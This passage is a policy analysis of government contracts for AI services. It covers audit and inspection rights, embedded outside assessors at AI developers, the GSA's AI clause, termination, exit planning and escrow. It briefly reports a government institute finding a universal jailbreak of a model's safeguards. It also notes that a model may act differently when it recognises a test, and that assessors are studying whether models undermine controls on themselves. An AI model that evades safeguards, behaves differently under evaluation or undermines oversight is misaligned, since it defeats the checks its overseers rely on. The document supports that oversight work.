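Those rules supplement the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), Regulation 2022/2554, which has applied to banks, insurers and most other financial firms since 17 January 2025. DORA does not govern public authorities that buy AI, but it shows how a legislature can impose audit terms that a single customer might never win in negotiation.

Article 30(3) applies to contracts for technology that supports a critical or important function. The contract must give the financial firm, anyone it appoints and its regulator "unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit", including the right to copy relevant documents on site. The supplier must co-operate fully. If an inspection would affect the rights of other customers, the parties can agree on another form of assurance. Article 28(6) requires the firm to decide in advance how often it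 will audit and, where the technology is complex, to check that its auditors have the skills to understand it.

Even a large bank may have little influence over a company the size of Microsoft, so DORA also gives regulators direct oversight of some suppliers. Under Article 31, the three European Supervisory Authorities, which cover banking, insurance and securities markets, designate the technology suppliers that are critical to the financial system. One of the three becomes the supplier's Lead Overseer and can demand information, investigate, inspect premises and issue recommendations (Articles 35 to 39). It can inspect premises outside the EU only if the supplier consents and the foreign government does not object.

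A supplier that refuses to provide information or admit inspectors faces a daily penalty of up to 1 per cent of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. A supplier that rejects a recommendation does not face this penalty, but it must explain its refusal within 60 days, and the overseer can make the refusal public. As a last resort, national regulators can order financial firms to suspend or end their use of the service under Article 42. DORA thus gives the overseer strong inspection powers but leaves enforcement of its recommendations to the financial firms' regulators, who act through the supplier's customers.

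The three authorities published their first list of critical suppliers on 18 November 2025. It named 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. OpenAI and Anthropic were not on it, although the cloud companies that host their models were. An overseer could examine how well such a host guards against failures and intrusions. DORA would be less useful to a regulator worried about a model that gives bad answers on a reliable service, because it focuses on keeping systems running securely.

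### Three ways to inspect an AI provider

An authority can learn about an AI service by reading the provider's records, testing how the model behaves, or examining the weights and the training that produced them. An audit clause written for ordinary IT mainly gives it access to the records.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, has relied heavily on records in its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. METR (2025) received internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. METR's evidence for its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) included five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. An inspector can learn from such material what the company knew and whether its public account was fair, but cannot find a fault there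 that nobody at the company noticed. A METR staff member who spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring and securing AI agents found several new vulnerabilities, which a reader of documents would probably have missed.

Behaviour tests can find faults in the model itself that the provider has missed. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) describes how the UK government's AI Security Institute tested the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 model. After six hours of expert work, the institute found a "universal jailbreak", a general technique for getting past the safeguards. OpenAI said that it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed the fix. The institute was unable to verify the final configuration, so its good evidence covered only the earlier safeguards, and it had to take OpenAI's word about the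 ones the public would use.

An audit clause for AI needs to cover the version in service and allow a new test whenever the provider changes it. Some contracts already give the buyer time to test. The UK government's 2025 contract with PA Consulting for Home Office technology work requires three months' notice of new software, except for urgent security changes. The US General Services Administration's AI clause also gives the government a right to test models.

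Testing, even of the right version, can prove that a model is able to do something dangerous, but no number of good answers can prove that it never will. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the AI safety lab Apollo Research, adds that a model may recognise that it is being tested and so may not behave typically. It also argues that tests of a finished model come too late for harm that arises while an AI company is using the model internally, and that many risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. A government buyer might care less about the provider's internal use, but it would care if an undetected fault in one model carried over to its successor.

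The terms of access affect what outsiders can learn and report. For its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final model, a "railfree" version and the model's raw written reasoning, which is more than an ordinary customer gets. But it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published. METR also cautioned that its main measurement depended heavily on how it chose to analyse the results.

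Evaluators who have the weights can retrain a copy of the model to find out which abilities the safeguards conceal, and study the calculations inside the model as it produces an answer. They can also compare the files with the ones in service, to confirm that the government is using the version they tested. But nobody can yet read through the billions of numbers in a large model, as an engineer reads program code, and list everything it would do. Access to training shows some of the model's history, such as which behaviour the developer rewarded and what earlier versions did. Using either kind of access takes skilled people and a lot of computing power, and few public bodies have both.

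### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In autumn 2026 the two companies began letting outside assessors work on their premises. Both had signed a White House accord in which AI companies promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. The team's six members have company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They can use roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors, and the company encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank regulators stationing examiners inside the largest banks.

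METR will publish its findings, and Anthropic has given up the right to veto them. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, including customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted material. A company that removed an embarrassing passage by calling it customer data would therefore risk a public complaint.

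OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, which improves on the approval OpenAI required for METR's tests in June, but the company can redact confidential information and ask for delays. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), a team of six will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors, and whether training encourages them to. OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a shorter assessment, with six weeks on site, of how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and similar behaviour.

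This is less than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but also concluded that the pilot fell short of the pledge.

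Anthropic's choice of METR has also drawn criticism. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued that METR is too small for the job and too close to the company, since some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges added that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it gives METR. The October terms, which came a month later, deal with part of this criticism by removing the veto on publication. They do not make METR comparable to a bank examiner, who enters under a law that the bank cannot cancel. (Some members of Congress have proposed bills that would place government evaluators inside AI companies.)

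The larger difficulty for a government buyer is that none of these assessors works for it. They choose their subjects themselves or negotiate them with the developer, and a benefits agency has no right to send them a question. An assessor working inside Anthropic also couldn't see how officials use a government-side deployment of Claude, since Anthropic itself can't see this. An agency could still use the assessors' work, and its contract might require the provider to hand over their full reports and notify it of serious findings. The contract might also let the agency request a wider scope, as the EU does for suppliers' audit reports in finance.

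### Protecting trade secrets

AI providers can object that inspection would expose their most valuable secrets. This objection is stronger than it would be for a cleaning company, because a single leak of the model weights could give away a product that cost a great deal to develop, and no court order could reliably undo the leak. As a customer, the government may also want to know the provider's costs before it negotiates the next price.

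Some private contracts deal with this by excluding trade secrets from the audit. ANA's *Contracting an Audit*, sample wording from an American advertisers' association, gives a client access to its agency's records on five business days' notice, but not to the agency's trade secrets. This works when the client mainly wants to check invoices. In an AI contract, the same exclusion could keep auditors from seeing the weights, the training methods and perhaps the safety tests.

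Other contracts let inspectors see sensitive material but restrict what they do with it. The International Institute for Sustainable Development's *Model Contract Clauses for Responsible Investment in Agriculture*, written for governments dealing with foreign investors, lets inspectors visit sites and question staff at the authority's expense. The inspectors must keep what they learn confidential and use it only for the audit. A similar term in an AI contract would stop a procurement team from using a safety inspector's notes to bargain over price. The Model Services Contract also requires auditors to follow any of the supplier's security procedures that the authority considers reasonable.

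The assessor arrangements suggest how to apply audit and inspection terms to a model. OpenAI provides a secure environment on its own site and has rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. Anthropic holds that evaluators should own no equity in the company they evaluate. Inspectors can also run their tests on the provider's computers without taking a copy of the weights, which removes the most serious risk.

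Redaction needs its own safeguard, because a provider could use it to hide bad news. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers read the full text of the risk report and could compare it with what Anthropic proposed to publish. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which also involved Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR stated that the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report noted. A government could require the same statement from any assessor whose report it relied on.

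These safeguards fit an inspection, which needs only temporary access. An authority that wanted to run the model itself would need a working copy of the weights and the details of its architecture, which Anthropic's terms allow it to keep out of METR's reports.

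## Suspension and termination, and the terms governments now write for AI

American contracts give the government strong rights to stop a service but hardly any right to run one. The standard federal clause closest to a step-in right covers construction. If a builder defaults, the government can end the builder's right to continue, take over the site and finish the job with the materials and equipment there. With a hosted AI service, there is nothing on the government's premises to take over.

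### The ordinary American and British tools

Under the standard clause in the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the US government's purchasing rulebook, a contracting officer can issue a written stop-work order that halts all or part of the work for up to 90 days, or longer if the supplier agrees. The supplier must keep its costs down during the pause. Before the period ends, the officer must either cancel the order or terminate the work it covers. If the work resumes, the supplier can claim a higher price or more time to the extent that the pause raised its costs or delayed it.

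Termination for convenience can take effect at once. In a commercial contract, the supplier receives a share of the price equal to the share of the work it has done, plus reasonable charges that it can show resulted from the termination. If an agency ends a $12 million contract for a new claims system when a third of the work is complete, and the supplier proves $300,000 in charges, the agency owes it $4.3 million. The supplier does not recover the profit it expected on the remaining work, whereas PFI investors usually recover their lost returns when an authority chooses to end the contract.

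If the supplier fails to perform, the agency can terminate for default, which commercial contracts call termination "for cause". It can then buy a similar service elsewhere and charge the old supplier the extra cost. If the unfinished work in the example was worth $8 million and a replacement costs $10 million, the old supplier owes $2 million. For most failures other than late delivery, the standard default clause first gives the supplier at least ten days to fix the problem. If a termination for default turns out to be unjustified, it counts as one for convenience, and the agency has to pay the supplier on that basis. The two sides might also argue about whether a different AI model is "similar" enough for its price to be a fair measure of the loss.

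Some of these details may change. Law360's *FAR Council Takes Aim At Acquisitions, Contract Terminations* reports that the Trump administration has proposed new rules on terminations as part of its rewrite of the Federal Acquisition Regulation.

The UK Ministry of Defence has a similar right under DEFCON 656B, its standard break clause for larger contracts. The ministry can end a contract even if the supplier is not at fault, with at least 20 business days' notice. It pays a fair price for unused materials and unfinished goods and covers losses the supplier cannot avoid, up to the contract price. During the notice period, it can tell the supplier which work to finish and which to leave. This is slower than an American termination, but it gives officials about four weeks during which the supplier must still perform.

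None of these rights gives the government the means to keep the service running afterwards. If a benefits agency terminates its AI contract on a Friday, new claims will still arrive on Monday. The agency may eventually recover the extra cost of a replacement, but it will need another way to decide claims in the meantime.

### The March draft and "any lawful Government purpose"

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, spent most of 2026 writing a standard clause for AI, numbered 552.239-7001 in its acquisition regulation, the GSAR. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), GSA circulated a first draft in January and an informal draft in March.

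The March text, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use the AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" for the length of the contract. The law firm Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* compares this wording with the Pentagon's demand in its dispute with Anthropic and notes the resemblance.

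The draft also stated that the system "must not refuse" to produce an answer or an analysis because of the supplier's "discretionary policies", but it would not have required the supplier to retrain the model or alter its weights. If a separate filter blocked a lawful request because of the supplier's usage policy, the supplier would probably have had to remove or adjust the filter. If the model itself had learned to refuse, the supplier could have left it unchanged, even though the agency would have had a licence for the refused use.

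The clause would have overridden any conflicting terms set by the contractor or the company behind the model. JD Supra's *GSA's New Proposed "American AI" Clause for Schedule Contracts* describes this as a departure from about a decade of GSA trying to match commercial software terms. An agency and its supplier could have agreed to change the licence for a particular order, but the draft did not list the testing and suspension terms among the terms they could change.

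Under those terms, the government could run automated tests on the deployed system at any time, using benchmarks it did not have to disclose. It could suspend use "until performance issues are satisfactorily addressed". The draft's "Unbiased AI Principles" required truthful and nonpartisan answers. If the government terminated the contract for cause because the system broke these principles, the supplier would owe reasonable decommissioning costs, which the draft neither capped nor defined.

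### The June draft

GSA published a revised draft for formal comment on 17 June under the title *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026). It replaced the licence for any lawful purpose with one that, as the law firm Venable (2026) noted, was "strictly limited" to the purposes and scope of work in the contract or order. The government would also receive only the model's commercially available features, so an agency that bought a model to summarise documents could not have used this licence to insist on help choosing military targets.

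Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) lists several other protections for suppliers. Suppliers would not have to disclose model weights, proprietary source code or trade secrets. They would owe decommissioning costs only if the government gave them specific written notice of a breach of the Unbiased AI Principles and then terminated the contract because they failed to fix it. The government would also have to reveal enough about its findings for the supplier to understand the complaint and respond.

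Crowell & Moring describe this as a requirement for notice and cure before termination for cause. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) quotes narrower wording, which makes notice a condition for recovering decommissioning costs and does not expressly remove the government's ordinary right to terminate for other failures. The draft set no number of days for the cure, and it capped the costs at a percentage left blank for each contracting officer to fill in.

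The government's right to suspend use until the supplier fixed performance problems stayed as it was in March. So did its right to test without warning, although the law firm Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* explains that the government would have to reveal its benchmarks if it cited bias as its reason for acting against a supplier.

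### The final text

GSA issued the final clause at the end of September as a "class deviation", an authorised departure from its published regulation. The clause took effect on 19 October, but contracting officers could use it as soon as it was issued, and they may also add it to existing contracts. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, explains that the clause will remain policy until GSA withdraws it or turns it into a regulation through formal rulemaking.

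The final text lets the government suspend use of the model "at any time", without specifying a ground or an end date. The earlier drafts tied suspension to performance problems and implied that it would end when the supplier solved them.

This right adds little when an agency uses a chatbot directly, since the agency rarely needs permission to stop. GSA itself suspended Anthropic's models on its shared platform in February, months before the clause existed. The right matters more when a contractor uses the model to deliver a larger service, because the agency can then require the contractor to stop using it. The right should also make it harder for a supplier to argue that the agency broke the contract by refusing to use what it had bought.

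The March draft did not address payment during a suspension, so the agency's position would depend on the rest of the contract. An agency that pays $6 million a year for a subscription and suspends the model for two months would spend $1 million on a service it did not use, unless another term reduced the price. It would also have to pay for any substitute.

The clause applies when an agency buys a large language model, or a product in which one is a material feature, and government data goes into or comes out of it. Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) adds that the clause takes precedence over conflicting supplier policies and terms of service, including terms that users accept by clicking a button. Before the licence was narrowed in June, it covered any lawful purpose, and a usage policy that bans weapons work would have conflicted with it. Such a policy probably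 does not conflict with the current licence, which is to use a commercial product for a defined task.

The supplier must tell the government within seven calendar days about a material change that increases bias, weakens the safety guardrails, or makes answers less accurate or truthful. In both drafts, the seven days ran from the date the supplier identified the change. If the final clause works the same way, a model could get worse on 1 March, and the supplier could notice on 20 March and tell the agency on 27 March. The agency would by then have relied on the worse model for nearly four weeks.

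Planned replacements are easier to manage. The March draft asked suppliers to make a reasonable effort to give agencies access to a new model alongside the old one, for 30 days if it was a major version and 15 days if it was a minor one. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, reports that the final clause also combines notice of changes with access to the successor and tests run by the buyer. He recommends that private companies copy this structure, because knowing when the old model will be withdrawn does not tell a customer whether the new one works. With a month of access, a benefits agency could run the same thousand past claims through both models and look at every case where they disagreed.

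If the government terminates for cause, the supplier's liability for decommissioning costs cannot exceed 25% of the value of the affected order. On an $8 million order the limit is $2 million, so an agency that spent $3 million removing the system would have to pay $1 million itself. The limit does not obviously cover the extra price of a replacement, which the agency can seek to recover under its ordinary rights.

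### No right to run the model

The March draft contains no step-in right, and the published analyses of the June and final texts do not report one. Two terms in the March draft come closest. One would have let the government "operate and access" the system, but only "through agreed-upon methods", which for a hosted service would normally mean logging in. The other required the supplier to provide a means of "human oversight, intervention, and traceability", which would help an official stop a bad decision or trace its source, but would not help an agency run the model on other computers after the supplier had left.

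The June draft, by contrast, confirmed that suppliers need not disclose their weights. An agency with a government-side deployment may already have access to a working copy of the model, but its right to keep using that copy would have to come from another part of the contract. In both drafts the government's licence lasted only as long as the contract or the work under it, so terminating for cause could also end the agency's permission to use the model.

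### What industry objected to, and what GSA changed

GSA received more than 75 comments over the summer, many from firms that build products on other companies' models. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, whose members sell commercial products to the government, objected that the June draft made such firms responsible for things they could not see or control. The coalition wrote that the major model developers will not negotiate their standard terms and do not provide individual compliance statements to each downstream customer. A contractor might learn of a supplier's change to the model only from the release notes.

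GSA accepted part of this argument. The June draft set separate flow-down terms for companies depending on whether they developed, hosted, adapted or delivered the model. The final text applies to subcontractors that handle government data. Nvidia had asked for this, writing that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". The main contractor now has to use "best efforts" to vet its AI subcontractors, and can cite documented checks as well as their promises. It remains responsible for implementing the clause. If a developer refuses the terms, the contractor may still have to find another model or give up the work.

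The changes on costs and reporting also followed the Coalition's requests quite closely. The Coalition had asked for a standard cap in place of the blank percentage, and GSA set one. It had complained that suppliers would have to report "any known non-adherence" within 72 hours, however trivial, and the final duty covers only material violations. It had warned that no current model could meet an absolute requirement to be truthful, and GSA replaced this with a duty to make reasonable efforts to give accurate answers. The phrase "unbiased AI principles" is mostly gone from the text.

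GSA's clause excludes AI tools that contractors use only internally, but expressly includes AI-enabled document and productivity tools, which the Coalition had wanted to exempt. Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies worried that the June draft might shut out open-source AI. The final clause relaxes the flow-down of its foreign-control rules for fully open models, whose code and training data are public, but not for models whose developers publish only the weights.

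GSA conceded much less on control. The trade association ACT (2026) objected that undisclosed tests and liability for decommissioning costs would make federal contracts look unstable and discourage small firms from bidding. GSA kept its right to test for bias, truthfulness, safety and any other factor it chooses, and it widened its right to suspend. The software industry group BSA had also warned that the June draft would limit federal access to the most advanced products. That will depend on how many developers refuse the terms, and the clause has been in force for less than two months. *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) describes the early reaction as a mixture of relief and continuing worry about how the clause will work in practice.

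### Model terms in the EU, Australia and the UK

A group of European public buyers, supported by the European Commission, updated its model clauses for buying AI in March 2025. The fuller version is for high-risk systems and follows the EU's AI Act. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency has published model clauses for suppliers that use AI in their work and for AI systems that suppliers build for agencies. Buyers add the European or Australian clauses to a main contract, which covers matters such as payment and termination. British buyers can use the Model Services Contract.

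| | GSA final clause | EU high-risk clauses | Australian clauses | UK Model Services Contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks by the buyer | Automated tests of the model | Audits of the supplier's compliance | Records of how the supplier used AI | Audits for any reason, including of systems |
| Changes | Notice of harmful changes within seven days; access to a successor model | Updated documents after a substantial change | Buyer's approval before the supplier uses AI | Depends on the contract; one for the Home Office requires three months' notice of new software |
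| Other companies | Flow-down to subcontractors that handle government data | Supplier answers for the system | Supplier answers for its use of AI | Flow-down to the most important subcontracts |
| Stopping the AI | Suspension at any time | A stop button or similar control | Buyer can refuse a proposed use | Step-in or termination |
| Termination for fault | 25% cap on decommissioning costs | Main contract | Main contract | Usually at least 30 working days to cure a material default |
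| Step-in | None | None | None | Yes |

A buyer would want both the EU's stop button and GSA's right to suspend. The right is of little use if officials cannot halt a system that is sending out decisions automatically, and pressing the button may lead to a dispute if the contract does not allow it.

The only form in the table with a step-in right was not written specifically for AI. A British authority could add the EU's technical duties to it and obtain a contractual right to control an AI service in an emergency, but the supplier would still have to be able to hand over that control. An outsourcing firm that rents access to a developer's model cannot pass on the weights because it does not have them.

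### Contracts as a substitute for regulation

Jessica Tillipman argues that contracts are a poor substitute for regulation, and the history of the GSA clause gives her a good deal of support. Between March and June, the government first demanded the right to use a model for any lawful purpose, then accepted a licence limited to the task in hand. Congress voted on neither position, and GSA can withdraw the final clause as easily as it issued it. An agency can also decide not to use its rights, and the people affected by an AI system usually cannot make it do so. If a model wrongly rejects a benefits claim, for example, the claimant cannot order a suspension because they are not a party to the contract.

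The government's interests as a customer may also differ from the public's. The March draft would have limited suppliers' freedom to refuse lawful requests, which some people would welcome as democratic control over private companies and others would see as the removal of a safeguard. A procurement office is a strange place to settle that disagreement, since its main job is to get agencies what they need at a reasonable price.

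The best argument for using buying power is its speed. GSA's clause took effect about nine months after the first draft circulated, and an agency can suspend a model without first proving a violation in court. The government also learns things as a user that a regulator might miss, particularly if it tests each new model on its own work. Private buyers can adopt the terms too, as Zava proposes. Tillipman herself helped improve the clause. At GSA's July listening session, she suggested a test for when records of AI use reveal too much about the government's activities, and the final definition resembles it.

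Buying power seems well suited to securing duties that a supplier can perform for one customer at modest cost, such as reporting changes or allowing tests. It is much less effective when a developer would rather lose the business than agree. The Coalition's account of developers that will not negotiate suggests that this could happen often, although the Coalition has an interest in making the clause look unworkable. Developers would probably resist a right to take over a frontier model more than anything GSA has asked for so far, because they would have to trust the government with their most valuable asset.

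GSA plans a formal rulemaking with another round of public comment, which would address some of the criticism about process. The rulemaking would not extend the clause to agreements that other departments sign under their own authority, including the Pentagon's "other transaction" agreements with the leading AI companies.

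## Exit plans, escrow and other preparations for running the service without the supplier

A right to step in is of little use to an authority that lacks the passwords, the software licences and people who know how the system works. The authority has to arrange these while the supplier is solvent and still wants its business. British contracts prepare mainly for exit, the permanent transfer of a service, but an authority could use much of the same material in a temporary takeover.

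### The exit plan and the registers

The supplier's exit plan must cover both an orderly departure and a sudden one. Under the UK Government's *Schedule 21 (Exit Management)* (2025), part of the Model Services Contract, an "Ordinary Exit" follows the expiry of the contract or at least six months' notice of termination. An "Emergency Exit" follows shorter notice or a wrongful termination by either side. For an Emergency Exit, the plan must assume that the supplier may be unable to help fully.

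The supplier reviews the plan every year. Once either side gives notice of termination, the supplier has 20 working days to submit a final version ready for immediate use. An authority that terminates on two weeks' notice would probably have to work from an older plan.

The supplier must also keep a register of the assets behind the service, including subcontracts and software licences, that records each one's owner, location and value. A separate database describes the technical infrastructure and operating procedures in enough detail for another firm to understand how the supplier provides the service. In a takeover, the database could save days of working out, for example, which server sends payments to the banks.

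Schedule 21 requires the supplier to hand over copies of the registers when the authority is preparing a new tender or ending the contract, but it does not mention step-in. The UK government advises authorities to review the registers with the supplier regularly. An authority that keeps its own recent copy will not have to ask for one during an emergency.

At exit, the authority can buy equipment that the supplier uses only for this contract. It pays the book value, less what it has already paid towards the equipment through the charges. If a server has a book value of £300,000 and the authority has paid £200,000 towards it, the price is £100,000. If the equipment also serves other customers, the supplier must obtain a perpetual, royalty-free licence for the authority to use it or, failing that, find a suitable alternative at the authority's expense.

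A commercial AI model would probably fall under the rule on shared assets. An outsourcing firm that rents access to the model cannot promise a perpetual licence unless the developer agrees, so the authority might end up paying for a different model. The authority could instead take over the firm's contract with the developer, if the developer's terms allow this. The service would then continue, but the authority would depend directly on the developer.

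### Staff and handover help

When a service in Britain moves to a new provider, the employees who mainly work on it normally move too, on their existing terms, under regulations known as TUPE. Schedule 21 forbids the supplier to discourage them from going. It also bars the supplier from rehiring them for 12 months, unless they answer a public job advertisement. If 40 people run a ministry's payments system, these rules could give the ministry most of the expertise it needs. They would help much less with a hosted AI service, because the provider's engineers work for all of its customers at once and few, if any, would transfer.

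The authority can also require handover help for up to 24 months after the contract ends, and can extend it to 30. During this time the supplier keeps running the service as required, normally to the same standards. It may also have to train the new staff and run the old and new systems side by side. The authority pays the rates in the exit plan, up to a capped estimate. If it requests an extension with less than six months' notice, the template allows the supplier to charge up to 20% more than the usual rate.

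These terms give the authority time to learn to run the service, provided the supplier still exists and co-operates. If the supplier refuses, the authority can sue for breach of contract, but compensation awarded a year later will not keep benefits paid in the meantime.

### Leaving a cloud provider under the EU Data Act

Cloud customers in the European Union have exit rights by law as well as by contract. The switching rules in the EU's Data Act, Regulation 2023/2854, have applied since 12 September 2025 and protect public bodies as well as companies. The contract cannot require more than two months' notice of a switch. The provider then normally has up to 30 days to complete it, while keeping the service running. If the 30-day limit is technically unfeasible, the provider must explain why within 14 working days of the request and can take up to seven months. The customer can also extend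 the period once, and afterwards has at least 30 days to retrieve its data.

An agency that gave notice on 1 March could therefore begin moving by 1 May, finish by 31 May and retrieve any remaining data until 30 June. If the provider justified the longest extension, the move could last until 1 December. Until 12 January 2027, providers may charge customers no more than the cost of switching. After that, they may not charge for switching, although a contract may still impose a penalty for leaving a fixed term early. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed lighter rules for many customised services under older contracts.

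For a hosted AI service, the agency could expect to take its prompts, the model's answers and its stored documents, but not the model's weights, because the Act excludes material protected by the provider's intellectual property rights or trade secrets. The Act therefore makes it easier to switch providers but does not help a government run the old provider's model. Its timetable is also too slow for most emergencies.

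### Planning for the supplier's insolvency

After Carillion's collapse, the British government began requiring important suppliers to explain how their failure would affect public services. The UK Government's *Schedule 22 (Service Continuity Plan and Corporate Resolution Planning)* (2025) contains two sets of requirements.

The first is an insolvency continuity plan, which the supplier submits within 40 working days of the contract's start as part of a wider continuity plan. It must cover the failure of the supplier, a key subcontractor or another company in the supplier's group, in enough detail for an insolvency practitioner, the professional who takes charge of a failed company, to carry it out. The supplier must test the wider plan at least once a year under the authority's supervision.

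The second, corporate resolution planning, applies if the authority has designated the contract as critical or the supplier depends heavily on public sector work. The Government Commercial Agency's *Call-Off Schedule 24 (Corporate Resolution Planning)*, for purchases under framework agreements, also recommends it for service contracts worth more than £10 million a year. Under Schedule 22, the supplier lists its group's public sector contracts, provides copies of those worth more than £5 million a year, explains how the group's companies depend on one another, and sets out their finances. For a critical contract, the supplier must provide this information within 60 days of the start, and the authority can terminate if it has not received the information within four months.

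With this information, officials could see which hospitals and prisons would lose a service on the same day. They would still have to find managers to keep the work going and money to pay wages. A supplier with a credit rating of AA- or better does not have to provide the information unless it gets into financial distress, and by then officials may have only days to read it.

A frontier AI provider that sells mainly to private customers would be covered only if an authority designated its contract as critical. If the provider were a subcontractor, the main supplier's resolution information would not describe the provider's finances. The insolvency continuity plan would have to address the provider's failure only if the contract named it as a key subcontractor.

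### Essential services in a crisis

American defence contracts can require a contractor to keep working through a crisis. The Department of Defense's *Continuation of Essential Contractor Services* (2010), clause 252.237-7023, covers services whose interruption could seriously impair defence systems or operations. The contract lists these services and includes the contractor's plan for continuing them. The contractor takes part in government drills. In a crisis it must perform the listed services "notwithstanding any other clause of this contract", and can negotiate fair payment for its extra costs afterwards. It must impose the same duty on subcontractors that provide essential services.

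A contractor that expects to be unable to perform must warn the government and do its best to help. The government can use its own employees, troops or other firms to provide the service during the crisis. This resembles step-in, but the clause does not give the substitutes access to the contractor's premises, software or equipment. They would have to use their own or rely on other contract terms.

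The Department of War kept the clause when it rewrote its service contracting rules, effective 1 February 2026. It is unclear how far the clause applies to AI. The rules require it in all contracts for services that support mission-essential functions, but they do not expressly mention commercial purchases, though they do for several neighbouring clauses. An "other transaction" agreement would include the clause only if the parties chose to add it.

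Where the clause applied, it could oblige an AI provider to continue a listed service, such as translating intercepted messages. It would be much less useful against a provider that refused to allow a new use, because a use the contract excluded would probably not be on the list.

### Sites the government already owns

At a government-owned, contractor-operated site, the state owns the plant and hires a company to run it. The United States uses this arrangement for its nuclear weapons laboratories and several army ammunition factories. Replacing the operator is then fairly manageable. The Department of Energy chose a new operator for Los Alamos National Laboratory in June 2018, and the company took over that November with the same buildings and most of the same staff. Britain's Ministry of Defence went further in July 2021, when it took ownership of the company that ran its Atomic Weapons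 Establishment, and the workers kept the same employer.

If the government owns the plant, it does not have to negotiate for access to buildings and machines in an emergency. It could do the same for AI by owning the data centre and the chips and letting a developer run its model there. OpenAI announced a step in this direction in January 2025, when it agreed to deploy one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos.

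The government would still need the developer's permission to keep using the weights and would depend on the developer for the next model. It would also have to keep buying new machines, because IT equipment is likely to become obsolete before it wears out, according to UK government guidance. The guidance still favours public ownership of the equipment at the end of a contract. Most IT equipment has little value by then, so the guidance recommends that authorities normally pay for it in full through the charges and then keep it.

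### Software escrow

Escrow helps an authority that relies on software it does not own. The supplier deposits the source code (the instructions that programmers write and can read) with an independent agent, who releases it to the authority if an agreed event occurs.

Suppose a small firm writes a payments system for a council and keeps the rights to it. The escrow agreement states what the firm must deposit and how often it must update the deposit. The escrow agent then verifies the material. A basic check might confirm only that the files are present and readable, while a fuller one would build the program from them and run it. If the firm becomes insolvent or stops maintaining the software, the council asks the agent to release the deposit. According to *What is AI escrow*, a sales page from the escrow company Codekeeper, the agent then usually notifies the firm, allows time for a dispute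 and delivers the material. The council also needs a licence that lets it modify the code and share it with a new contractor.

The Model Services Contract does not include escrow terms, but the parties can add them. The UK government suggests considering escrow when the supplier keeps ownership of software written for the contract. If the authority owns the software, it should take the code directly. The guidance on other software is confusing because it recommends escrow for proprietary software from a firm in financial trouble, but lists "Supplier Software" and "Third Party Software" among the cases where escrow is inappropriate.

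A deposit can also be useless. If the supplier last updated it in January and changed the payment rates in April, the code released from escrow in June will pay people the wrong amounts. The deposit may lack the tools or outside components needed to build the program. Even with complete code, programmers who have never seen it may take months to change it safely. Regular updates and a full test build would deal with the first two problems. The third requires training programmers before the supplier fails, and the council has to pay for that whether or not it ever needs the code.

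Escrow suits insolvency better than most other emergencies. If a supplier merely refuses to allow a particular use, neither of the two events that usually trigger release has occurred. Escrow also doesn't help when the software itself is dangerous, because the copy would be just as dangerous.

### Microsoft's code in Switzerland

In April 2025 Microsoft promised Europe an arrangement similar to escrow for an entire cloud. It said it would store backup copies of its code in a secure repository in Switzerland and give European partners the legal rights to use it, so that they could keep services running if a court ever required Microsoft to suspend them. Microsoft also promised to challenge in court any government order to stop its European cloud operations.

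As worded, the condition does not cover Microsoft's insolvency or its own decision to stop serving a customer. It is also unclear what would happen if Microsoft had to obey a government order while still challenging it. US export controls can apply to American software abroad, so an order might also forbid the partners to use the code. Microsoft said an independent auditor would verify its European commitments, but it did not mention a trial in which a partner would rebuild a service from the repository.

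A year later, Microsoft executives Abu-Ltaif and Bullwinkel (2026) reported in *One year on* that the promise to fight suspension orders was now binding in contracts with European national governments and the European Commission. The executives did not mention the Swiss repository.

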